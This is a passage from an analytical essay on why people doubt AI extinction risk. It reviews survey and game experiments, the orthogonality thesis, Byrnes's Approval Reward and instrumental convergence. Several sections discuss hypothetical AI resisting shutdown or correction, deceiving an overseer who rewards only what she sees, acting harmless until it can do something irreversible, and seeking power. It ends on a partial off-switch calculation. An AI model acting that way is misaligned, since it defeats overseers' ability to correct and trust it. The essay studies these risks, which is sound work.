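| Study 1b: an unintelligent AI becomes superintelligent | +0.78 | +1.02 | +0.01 |
| Study 2a: as 1a, with the narrow definition of intelligence | +0.89 | +1.32 | −0.08 |
| Study 2b: as 1b, with the narrow definition of intelligence | +1.07 | +1.05 | −0.17 |
| Study 3: direct questions about change | +0.92 | +0.78 | +0.46 |

Perceived morality rose in all nine experiments. Trust rose in eight, although Myers and Everett write as if it rose in all nine. Perceived danger rose clearly in four, hardly moved in three, and fell slightly in two, though those falls are statistically inconclusive. Studies 2b and 3 described much the same breakthrough, yet perceived danger fell slightly when people rated OmegaAI before and after it, and rose when Myers and Everett asked directly what it would change. People's beliefs about the danger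 can't be very settled if their answers depend so much on how the question is put.

Many people in Study 3 probably expected an AI that was both more trustworthy and more dangerous, though the averages alone could also come from two groups that each expected only one of these. If the slider ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about 78% of people expected more trustworthiness and about 68% expected more danger, so at least 46% must have expected both.

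People can think a smarter AI would be both more caring and more dangerous, just as a patient may trust a brilliant surgeon more than a mediocre one and still know that the brilliant one could do more harm if she wanted to. Myers and Everett suggest that higher intelligence raises perceived danger by making an AI more able to do harm, but partly offsets this by making people think the AI cares more about avoiding harm. In support of this, people in Study 3 who expected a larger rise in motivation to avoid harm also expected a smaller rise in danger, but the evidence for that link is weak. If Myers and Everett are right, people fear a superintelligence less than they would if they considered only its power.

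This makes it harder to describe doubters as people who think powerful machines are harmless. It may also help explain why people who see AI as a serious risk still trust it with their own affairs. In Pilot C, which began with the kind of system people already use, participants thought the superintelligent version was slightly more moral, but they trusted it less and considered it more dangerous. The reassuring belief that smarter machines will be kinder may be weakest for superintelligence, where it matters most.

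The experiments have other limits as an explanation for doubt about extinction. They measured trust and perceived danger with one question each, and none of the questions was about whether OmegaAI might kill everyone. The agents were hypothetical, so the answers don't show how much people would rely on a real system. All the samples were from the UK, and people elsewhere may connect intelligence with morality differently. People also evidently don't expect intelligence to bring kindness in every case, since Myers and Everett cite earlier work by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated immorality with humans artificially given superhuman mental ability.

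### Whether a superintelligence could have terrible goals

None of this shows whether the belief is true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He asks readers to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which are things an agent wants for their own sake, on the other. According to the thesis, almost any point on the graph represents an agent that could in principle exist, so a superintelligence could want nothing except to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

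Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. He makes some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

Stuart Armstrong (2013), who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that exceptions like these make the thesis false if people take it literally. He therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for any agent to use, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any of the remaining goals. Human history gives this claim some support, since brilliant scientists have included the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a bomber. But a few famous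 examples aren't enough to establish whether intelligence and goodness tend to go together.

In his better argument, he imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects it to an AI that is no cleverer than a person and whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This AI asks the oracle what each available action would lead to, then takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the two systems amount to a superintelligent agent with the same goal. The setup works for nearly any goal, so anyone who thinks a superintelligence must be kind has to say that nobody could ever build the oracle.

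A believer in kind machines could reply that the oracle would itself become moral and refuse to help. Armstrong finds this hard to accept, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if that ability disappeared whenever someone tried to use it for a different goal. He also imagines builders who had bad goals and knew that intelligence tended to make machines good. They would do everything they could to prevent it, and kindness would be inevitable only if all such builders failed, however hard they tried and however well they understood the problem.

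Most readers may now agree with Armstrong about what is possible, but people's doubts are usually about what is likely. A car of any colour can be fast, but if most fast cars were red, you could still guess a car's colour better by knowing its speed. Bostrom says that if designers succeed in giving a superintelligence a particular goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and the goal could be a kind one. Armstrong says his thesis matters to AI designers in practice mainly as a warning that intelligence isn't enough to guarantee good goals.

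Myers and Everett go further at one point, writing that if the orthogonality thesis is true, we should be able to infer nothing about an AI's goals from its intelligence. The thesis doesn't imply this, and the claim conflicts with their statement elsewhere that the thesis is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and moral behaviour.

### The philosophers on the other side

Many philosophers have thought reason and goodness are more closely connected than this. Socrates argued that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that no one knowingly does wrong. Kant grounded moral agency in rationality. On either view, a being that did something monstrous would have failed to understand something, and a superintelligence would presumably understand more than we do.

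Alan Gewirth, a twentieth-century philosopher, tried to derive morality from the logic of action. He argued, roughly, that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to act, so she must claim a right to them. She claims this right simply because she is an agent, so consistency requires her to grant it to every other agent. Armstrong reports that some writers on AI have used Gewirth's argument as a starting point for machine morality. Its weak point is the move from needing something to having a right to it. A machine could need electricity and take steps to get it without claiming a right to it. Even if the argument were sound, it would restrain only a machine that cared about being consistent in this way.

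Moral realists offer what is probably the most serious case. They believe that there are moral facts which don't depend on what anyone thinks, just as there are facts about chemistry, and a more intelligent mind should be better at discovering facts. Some realists add that recognising a moral reason necessarily motivates any rational agent to act on it. To get from there to the conclusion that a superintelligence would spare humanity, someone needs all of these premises:

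1. There are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would come to know them.
3. Knowing them would motivate it.
4. That motivation would outweigh its other goals.
5. The moral facts would tell it to keep humans alive.

The last premise is not obviously true, though most people would take it for granted. If the true morality were only about maximizing total happiness, for example, a superintelligence might conclude that it should replace people with beings that were easier to please.

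Bostrom mostly attacks the premises about knowledge and motivation. David Hume thought that beliefs lead to action only when combined with a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral fact and do nothing about it. But Bostrom argues that even if moral beliefs can create desires, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be superb at planning but lack some faculty that a full understanding of morality requires. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, unless it will happen on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

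Critics have challenged both replies. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that Bostrom relies on the possibility of final goals that are both stable and overwhelming. The systems that companies train today may not have such goals. But if their goals can shift, kind goals can't be relied on to last either. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, an online essay, argues that if moral truths are self-motivating, they would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. A moral realist might add that a superintelligence that understood physics, economics and human psychology better than anyone would be peculiar if it couldn't grasp moral facts.

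A smart machine that doesn't care about morality is less strange than it seems, because it could still know what people call right and wrong. Like a con man, it could predict our moral judgements perfectly and lack only the kind of understanding that makes a person care. Moral realists who say this wouldn't be real understanding may be correct, but they still need a reason to think that a machine built to predict and plan would acquire the real kind.

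Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the standard argument for AI risk against Müller and Cannon, who objected that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, an AI able to outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which might include the ability to question its own goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at achieving them. But an agent that questions its goals has to judge them by some standard, which could be any of a great many.

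Anyone who claims that intelligence guarantees kindness has to establish every premise in the argument, while a defender of the orthogonality thesis only has to find one that fails for some possible mind. When Armstrong posted a draft of *General Purpose Intelligence* online, he said the paper would succeed if it made people argue for the view that a smart AI would figure out the right morality, instead of assuming it. To defend the extinction claim, though, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the systems companies are likely to build would lack moral motivation or have too little of it, which doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis.

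### Larger models agree with people more

The best evidence for the common belief comes from existing systems. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 configurations of LLMs a set of life-and-death dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project about whom a self-driving car should save. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Kazuhiro Takemoto measured how far each model's choices were from human preferences and found that the distance D shrank as the size S grew:

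D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large would be about 21% closer to human preferences, and a model roughly a thousand times as large would halve the distance. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also agreed with people more, and this difference was larger among smaller models.

This gives doubters some real evidence. People who have watched chatbots improve have also watched them become more sensible about moral questions, and could reasonably expect the trend to continue. The OmegaAI paper accepts the correlation but says that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. Myers and Everett attribute it largely to deliberate work by developers, who train models on human ratings, give them written principles and test them for bad behaviour. They say a capable model without that training doesn't show the same agreement.

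They are probably right that training is essential, but the contrast between training and intelligence is too sharp. Takemoto found that the effect of size persisted after he controlled for model family. Developers presumably train the members of a family in similar ways, so the larger ones seem to learn more from the same training. A doubter can therefore drop the claim that intelligence brings kindness and argue that smarter machines are easier to teach, and that companies have strong reasons to teach them. This argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. To answer it, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on their separate argument that developers can't choose a system's goals with any precision.

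It is harder to say what the models have learned from this teaching. Takemoto measured whether they give the answers people prefer, which is a test of moral competence. Myers and Everett argue that training on human ratings teaches models to comply with people's preferences, not to be concerned for their welfare. They don't offer a test that could distinguish compliance from concern, and a model's answers to dilemmas can't provide one, because a model that cared would give the same answers as one that had only learned what to say. How models act when they could gain by misbehaving is better evidence.

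Myers and Everett also worry that the belief could undermine itself. It is roughly accurate now because developers work so hard on safety, but people who think intelligence alone makes machines safe may stop demanding that work. Competition could lead a company to cut back on safety training, or someone could release a powerful open model that has had none. The breakthrough in the OmegaAI story is such a case, because it makes the machine more intelligent with no mention of retraining.

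## The expectation that machines will cooperate and keep rules as people do

People may expect a machine to behave well without considering how intelligent it is. They spend their lives among others who mostly wait their turn, answer when spoken to and return favours, so they may expect the same of anything that acts a little like a person.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and reciprocated their help. Nass and Moon call this behaviour mindless, meaning that people follow a social habit without asking whether it fits. They say that anthropomorphism can't explain it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, explains that Nass and Moon took anthropomorphism to mean a conscious belief that a thing has human traits. They thought people responded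 to computers automatically, because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially.

In an experiment published in 1994, a desktop computer taught Stanford students some facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. The students rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the machine that had taught them and 4.5 on the other one, though there were only ten students in each group. Similarly, people usually give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about himself than when someone else asks about him.

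Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, and the average rating was 5.7 on both machines. A sample of that size would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original one. She suggests that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new to them. She also acknowledges that people may now assume all computers share data, in which case they may have been polite in both rooms. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the original effect should still hold for chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and behave far more socially. That is a reasonable guess, but it implies that people aren't polite to a machine just because it is a computer.

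Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) theorize in *On seeing human* that people are more likely to see something as humanlike when their knowledge of humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to understand and predict what it will do, and when they lack company. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* adds that a human appearance or way of speaking brings that knowledge to mind, and that people are more likely to look for human intentions in something they find hard to interpret. A chatbot meets all three conditions, since it writes like a person, nobody can fully predict it, and it is always available to lonely people.

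Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) write in *Social Cognition Unbound* that seeing something as humanlike has implications for whether it can influence people, is accountable for what it does and deserves moral care. But the theory doesn't predict that people will expect kindness. People also imagine angry gods and moody computers, and someone who thinks of an AI as humanlike could just as easily worry that it will resent her. Anthropomorphism may explain why people attribute human motives to AI, but not why doubters mostly think of the pleasant ones.

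### Trusting a machine without returning the favour

Economic games are a better test of what people expect, because a wrong guess costs them money. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used two. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

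*Algorithm exploitation* (2021) found that people were more willing to take advantage of a cooperative AI than of a cooperative person. Karpus and his colleagues later compared 604 Americans from that study with 600 people they recruited in Japan in 2021. Each participant played one game once, against either a person or an AI, and earned points that were converted into small cash bonuses. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

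| Share who cooperated, from Karpus and colleagues | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The first players were willing to rely on an AI. A first player who cared only about money should trust the second player if the chance of a fair split is above 30/70, or about 43%. More than three-quarters of the Americans took that risk with an AI, slightly more than did with a person. Among Americans in the second role, 83% predicted that the AI would cooperate with them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 51% expected cooperation from an AI and 59% expected it from a person, a difference that could be due to chance.

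Americans in the second role were much less generous to the AI. They chose knowing that the first player had trusted them, but only 34% returned an AI's trust, compared with 75% who returned a person's. They may just have thought, sensibly, that a program wouldn't mind losing. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 for Japanese participants who had done the same. LMU's *Philosophy*, the Munich university's account of the research, suggests that guilt explains the difference between the countries.

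Karpus and colleagues say that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan, which is a little too strong. Japanese second players also cooperated less with the AI than with humans, by 10 percentage points, and the sample was too small to tell whether that gap was real. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the US. De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, found that people see machines as "them" rather than "us" and cooperate with them less. Changing the ethnicity of a machine's virtual face reduced this bias among both Japanese and American participants, so the bias presumably exists in Japan too. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, summarise other research in which people were often less cooperative with AI than with humans and more willing to exploit it. *One size fits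 all?* similarly reports that people were less considerate towards robots than they are towards each other.

Participants who expected humanlike cooperation may just have believed what they were told, though. Before the game, Karpus and colleagues told them that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions in much the way people are. The games therefore don't show what people would expect from a machine without that introduction. People outside the laboratory hear something similar, since companies describe their chatbots as helpful.

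People's willingness to trust an AI without repaying it suggests that many don't think of its cooperation as one side of a bargain. A human colleague who does someone a favour may want one back, and may stop helping if he never gets it. People seem to expect an AI to cooperate more as they expect a lift to arrive, without wondering what it gets in return. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to ask when the AI would stop cooperating.

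### Approval Reward

Cooperating with strangers is normal human behaviour. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports an experiment in which 101,123 people in 125 countries played an anonymous two-player game once, and about two-thirds chose to cooperate. Among the American second players, three-quarters gave up 30 points for a stranger they would never meet. Any explanation of why people expect cooperation has to start with why they cooperate so much themselves.

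Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, expects future AI to be ruthless, but he thinks people who share his view should explain why humans mostly aren't. He proposes an answer, and in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025), he uses it to explain why people find the case for dangerous AI so strange.

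Byrnes treats the brain as a system that learns from built-in rewards, such as food when we're hungry, and penalties, such as pain. He thinks there is also a social reward, which he calls Approval Reward. It works most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. If you're talking to someone and they seem pleased, your brain produces a reward, and if they seem upset, a penalty. So you start to want them to like you and what you're doing.

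The reward then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes thinks this is how people come to follow rules when nobody is watching. A man who finds a wallet in an empty street may feel a little ashamed when he thinks of keeping it and a little proud when he thinks of handing it in. The feeling itself punishes or rewards him, even if no one finds out. Byrnes doesn't regard the drive as purely good, because he thinks it also makes people seek credit and status, avoid blame, and punish those who break rules.

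He argues that most ways of rewarding an AI would not have this effect. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. The robot would learn to want her to notice it following them, rather than to be proud of following them. It could satisfy that want equally well by deceiving her, because she can reward only what she sees. People's internal reward responds to their own thoughts and plans, so they can't hide a shameful plan from it as they could from a neighbour.

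Byrnes suspects that Approval Reward acts thousands of times a day in most people. They are so used to it that they can hardly imagine a mind without it. When they wonder what a powerful machine would do, they probably imagine what they would do in its place, and assume without realising it that the machine shares their concern for what others think.

### Six intuitions

Byrnes traces six common intuitions to Approval Reward. One is that it is normal, and often good, for someone's goals to change over the years. A machine that planned to cure cancer would have a reason to prevent a change in its goals, since a future version that no longer wanted a cure wouldn't work on one. Humans feel less pressure to keep their goals fixed, Byrnes argues, because they want to have the desires their friends and heroes would admire, and those people often admire personal growth.

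People also feel that their considered desires have a different source from their urges. Someone can have an urge to eat candy and a considered desire not to have that urge. Byrnes recalls a senior funder of AI safety work telling him that urges come from human nature and desires from "reason". If that were true, a more rational machine would presumably have better desires, which is close to the belief that smarter machines will be kinder. Byrnes thinks considered desires come mostly from Approval Reward, which is as much a part of human nature as hunger. A machine without it would have no second set of desires to restrain the first, so thinking harder would mainly help it get what it already wanted.

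The doubt depends most on the intuition that helpfulness and deference are natural. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if normal people were trying to help some creatures who really disliked it, the people would say they should try something else. Byrnes agrees, but thinks they would say so because the creatures' disapproval feels bad to them. A machine with Approval Reward would probably feel the same way, while a machine without it would treat the objection as only a fact about the creatures, to take into account or work around. Humans sometimes do this too. A vet who needs to inject a struggling cat holds it still instead of looking for a plan the cat would endorse, because she cares about its health and not about its opinion of her.

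Researchers call a machine "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Doubters tend to assume that a helpful machine would be corrigible, since a helpful person who learns that she is doing harm will usually stop. But a vet who is sure that a treatment will help an animal keeps going when the animal struggles. A machine that was sure it knew what was good for people might likewise keep going when they tried to shut it down.

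People also intuitively find it suspicious when someone carries out an unusual long-range plan. An 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor won't be one for perhaps fifteen years, and she has never experienced the reward of being one. Byrnes thinks she almost always goes to chemistry class today because of an immediate feeling of pride. Someone saving for a car also enjoys saving, because he can tell his friends about it or imagine telling them. People are so used to this that they assume they are missing something when they see someone take the first step of a plan that earns no approval.

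Byrnes's example is earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary to charity. He says that ordinary people usually assume anyone who claims to be doing this is lying and wants the money and status. It hardly occurs to them that someone would act purely for the sake of distant results when others disapprove. He adds that earning to give has become more common now that a community admires it. He sees the same attitude in fiction, where it is mostly villains who have clever, unconventional schemes, while heroes save the friend in front of them and everything works out.

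Researchers who expect AI to be dangerous assume that a powerful machine would normally act by consequentialist planning, which means searching for actions that bring about a desired outcome. To most listeners, this sounds like a description of a psychopath. Byrnes's account would explain why they ask what made the machine so wicked, when the researchers meant only that it was good at planning and had nothing else to restrain it.

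Some people believe that a society's norms enforce themselves. Byrnes asks readers to imagine a society where they can trust nobody. You have a burglar alarm, but the installer might be a thief. The alarm company has a good reputation, but the people who vouch for it might be in on the scheme. Soldiers could use their weapons to set their own taxes to zero, and the officials who count votes could sell them. No set of checks could make such a society work, because the people running them would be as untrustworthy as everyone else.

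Byrnes thinks societies work because about 99% of people are internally motivated to follow norms and punish those who don't. With that many on their side, honest police and judges have a decent chance of catching the rest. He doesn't think well-designed institutions would be enough alone, and points out that a deeply corrupt country doesn't turn into Switzerland when it gets a good constitution. If powerful AIs had no internal motivation to follow norms, each new one would add to the minority that police and judges have to catch.

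The 99% figure is a rough guess at the share of people who have the motive at all. It can't be the share who cooperate on any given occasion, since a quarter of American second players took everything from a person who had trusted them.

Finally, people think it is abnormal to treat others as machinery to be manipulated whenever that is useful. Byrnes considers such behavior the obvious default for a mind without social drives, which would study people much as a mechanic studies a car engine.

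### How well the account holds up

Approval Reward is a hypothesis, as are the groups of brain cells that Byrnes thinks produce it. His evidence is mostly indirect. He argues that the behaviour starts early in life and appears reliably, that people differ in how much they care about fitting in, and that they can't stop caring about admiration even when they know it won't lead to anything. This makes an innate drive plausible, but a habit children learn very young might look much the same.

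A commenter on Byrnes's essay complained that if Approval Reward can explain saving for a car, it can explain almost anything, and that it was unclear how its predictions differ from a rival theory's. Another thought the saver might just enjoy making progress. Byrnes replied that Approval Reward is one of dozens of innate drives, and that others can also produce plans. A hungry man will drive to buy food even if he is embarrassed about it. This concession is sensible, but it makes the account harder to test, because any behaviour that doesn't fit can be attributed to another drive.

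Byrnes's explanation of the doubt could still be right even if not all of this is true. It requires that people have some inner motive for keeping rules, that a machine might lack this motive, and that people overlook this difference when they imagine the machine. Hardly anyone would deny that people have such a motive, but it is harder to show that it causes the doubt. People would also expect cooperation simply from noticing that nearly everyone they deal with cooperates, whatever happens in their brains. If Byrnes is right, people who care unusually little about approval should find a ruthless AI easier to imagine, and researchers could test this with a questionnaire.

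The angriest critic objected to the idea that intelligence is ruthless unless something restrains it. This commenter wrote that humans, our only example of general intelligence, are deeply social. The commenter also argued that an AI able to deceive and manipulate whole societies would need to understand people very well, and that in humans such understanding is closely tied to empathy.

Byrnes answered that even humans can understand people without caring about them. About 1% of people are more or less sociopathic, and the others can turn their compassion off. Prisons have locks because the builders understood that prisoners want to escape, and a torturer relies on his victim having feelings. This is a good answer to the claim that understanding people requires caring about them, but it doesn't show that a machine would understand people without caring about them. A doubter can also fairly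 reply that most people who understand others care about at least some of them.

### Reputation and law

Perhaps people cooperate because it benefits them. One commenter suggested that asking what your community would approve of is an efficient rule in a world too complicated to predict. For example, a waiter you tip and expect never to see again might save your life later that day. A clever machine could reach the same conclusion without any innate concern for approval.

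The Trust game shows when this works. Suppose that the same two players meet repeatedly, that there is a probability δ of another round after each one, and that the first player stops trusting the second for good if she ever takes the 100 points. A completely selfish second player who always returns the trust earns 70 points a round. If she cheats, she gets 100 once and 30 in every later round. Returning the trust pays at least as well when

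70/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 30δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 3/7. If the chance of another round is above about 43%, even a player with no conscience should behave well.

Repeated dealings could give machines a reason to cooperate too, which is one of the doubters' better arguments. But this depends on the first player being able to withhold something. If the second player could take 100 points in every round without permission, she would have no selfish reason to share them, however many rounds remained. An AI that needs people to supply electricity and repair its hardware has a reason to keep their trust, but the extinction claim concerns a superintelligence that no longer needs them.

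Byrnes similarly replies that a smart agent learns why its rules are useful and drops them when the reason no longer applies. For example, he usually wears boots in snow, but because he knows why, he sometimes goes without them, and he does better than someone who never would. The argument is convincing for an agent that can tell when a rule has stopped being useful. But an AI that was unsure whether people could still catch and punish it might keep the rules for a long time, which would give people some protection while it was still weak.

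Commenters also suggested that a world with many AIs might be safer, because the weaker ones would have reasons to resist any AI that tried to dominate, and would value reputation and trust among themselves. Byrnes allows that superintelligences might find ways to hold one another to agreements. But an agreement protects those who can enforce it. In the nineteenth century, European powers negotiated how to divide Africa, and their agreements did nothing for the people who lived there.

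Law raises the same difficulty, since courts and police can only restrain those they have power over. Cooperation does seem to depend on more than individual character. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) found that it varies between countries, tends to be higher in richer ones, and is embedded in each society's wider social system. A doubter could infer from this that institutions make people cooperative, and hope that they would do the same for machines. But it could equally be that cooperative people build better institutions, as Byrnes would expect.

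One commenter thought commercial incentives would be enough to get companies to make AI behave, because frightening systems are hard to sell. Byrnes replied that a capable system with bad intentions would act harmless until it could do something irreversible, that companies could make money from it in the meantime, and that researchers build impressive systems even when there's no profit in it. The commenter answered that making products highly reliable would already solve much of the problem. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that a system with bad intentions is less dangerous when it is unreliable, just as people planning a coup are less dangerous if they all have dementia.

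His joke assumes that the group is already planning a coup, but the commenter argued that companies that test and correct their products may never build such a system. Commercial pressure probably removes the faults that customers notice. It protects much less against a fault that appears only once the machine is powerful enough to ignore its customers.

### Whose approval would a machine want?

Byrnes regards the expectation of cooperation as broadly accurate for humans, but he thinks its accuracy for a machine depends on how people build it. If powerful AI comes from reinforcement learning, he expects it to have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately put it there, which nobody yet knows how to do. Systems based on LLMs learn largely by imitating humans, so they already behave to some extent as if they wanted approval. Optimists find this encouraging, while pessimists call it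 fake or fragile and expect it to break down as the systems become more powerful. Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right ("Beats me"), partly because he doubts that imitation will ever produce an AI that powerful.

Even a machine that wanted approval might not want it from people. One commenter pointed out that birds have preferences, but people don't consult them when deciding what to have for lunch. Another commenter said he had replaced the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional character he chose. He said he then began to feel proud of selfish acts and was hardly affected by the deaths of people he loved. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that the drive can stay the same while its effects change completely. Byrnes says he has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in an AI, and he doesn't claim to know.

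The American second players presumably had the usual human desire for approval, but for most of them it did not extend to the AI.

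## The question of why a machine would want to kill anyone

When one person kills another, the police look for a motive, and they often find hatred, greed or ambition. A machine seems to have none of these, so people who hear that advanced AI would kill everyone ask why it would want to. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes a similar point, that people are scared by a machine that wants something rather than by one that knows a lot.

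Some doubters think the fear itself needs explaining. A psychologist's Quillette essay, *Irrational AI-nxiety*, compares it to ghost stories, in which death turns an ordinary person into a determined killer for no apparent reason. Strangers were often dangerous to our ancestors, so people may have evolved to suspect the worst of any unfamiliar mind. That might explain why films about killer robots are gripping, but it can't show whether advanced AI would be dangerous, since our ancestors' suspicions of strangers were sometimes correct.

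### A drive that evolution built

The best-known expert version of the question comes from Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he asked why an AI would ever want to disable its safeguards, and accused people who expect this of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He explained his reasons at more length in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, taken from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is a competition, so human brains combine reasoning with desires to beat rivals and collect resources. In his view, a machine that people designed could be just as clever and want only to serve. His example is the shmoo, a comic-strip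 creature that happily barbecues itself for people to eat.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made nearly the same argument a year later in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to dominate anyone. Female Asian elephants are among the cleverest animals and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. AI never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun conclude that its intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on AI and evolution, notes that this view implies we might be threatened by aliens that evolved in a distant galaxy but not by intelligence we made ourselves.

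Many people who fear AI agree with most of this. In a passage that appears in HotAir's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines*, Bostrom writes that an AI could be much less like us than an alien would be. The alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and offspring. But Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion from Pinker. If goals have to come from something other than intelligence, as Pinker says, kindness does too. Evolution gave people loyalty to their group and concern for their reputation as well as ambition, and a machine that didn't evolve may lack all three.

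Pinker, Zador and LeCun's argument therefore depends on developers being able to give a machine the goals they choose, which MIRI denies. They also wrote before LLMs became widespread. LLMs didn't evolve, but they learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about ambition and revenge. This weakens the claim that machines inherit nothing from our evolutionary past. It equally weakens Bostrom's claim that a machine that calculates digits of pi would be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

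### Reasons that need no hatred

The standard answer is that a machine wouldn't need a separate motive to kill. This is the idea of instrumental convergence, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Bostrom developed under that name in 2012. Bostrom claims that some things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

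*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the usual one-line summary of the argument, Stuart Russell's "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. It therefore has a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct and it has no feelings about being off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney lists other aims that researchers derive in the same way, including gaining resources, information and intelligence, keeping options open, and keeping the same goal. He thinks many, if not all, are forms of power, meaning an ability to get what one wants.

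Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, recall a story by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky about a machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The machine turns the whole planet, including everyone on it, into computers to work on the proof. It kills people because it has a use for the matter they are made of or, in other versions of the story, because they might interfere.

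People already know that someone can kill without hatred. A driver who is late for work and hits a pedestrian didn't want anyone to die, and neither did a factory owner who dumped solvent in a river to save money. Both had ordinary motives but took too little care. So it may be more useful to ask what would stop a machine from killing people than why it would want to.

In Popular Science, Pinker calls stories like Minsky's self-refuting. They require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but can't understand an instruction. He says that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence.

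Pinker is right that a superintelligence would understand what we meant. In one of his examples, a machine told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. The machine would be stupid if it thought the engineers wanted this, but it could know exactly what they wanted and still care only about the water level. Pinker's point about testing is better, though tests are less useful if a machine has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs to.

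### A villain or a flood

Because the question about motive comes up so often, one proposal is to describe advanced AI as a natural disaster instead of a villain. People already accept that a flood can kill a great many people without hating them or wanting them dead, so the comparison avoids a long explanation of instrumental convergence.

The comparison with a flood leaves out planning. Water held back by a higher levee won't look for another way into the town or wait until the inspectors have gone home. The extinction claim is about a machine that would do such things, so someone who pictures a flood may conclude that ordinary precautions will be enough. Companies also decide whether to build powerful AI, and comparing it to a natural disaster obscures that decision. The comparison is unfair to doubters as well, because a machine might be able to care about people, whereas water can't.

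A mining company that wants the ore under a village may be a better comparison. It has no grudge against the villagers, but it makes plans and will look for a way around anyone who objects. The law or its managers' consciences might also hold it back. Because a company consists of people, the comparison may overstate how much human feeling the machine has.

### A machine with an off switch

A small calculation shows how much depends on the machine's strength and how much on its concern for people. Suppose an agent has one goal, worth 1 point if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. While people can switch it off, it succeeds with probability 0.90. If it removes that possibility, the probability rises to 0.99. An attempt at removal works with probability q, and if it fails, people shut the agent down. The attempt also harms people, which the agent counts as a cost of c points. It will make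 the attempt only if

0.99q − c > 0.90

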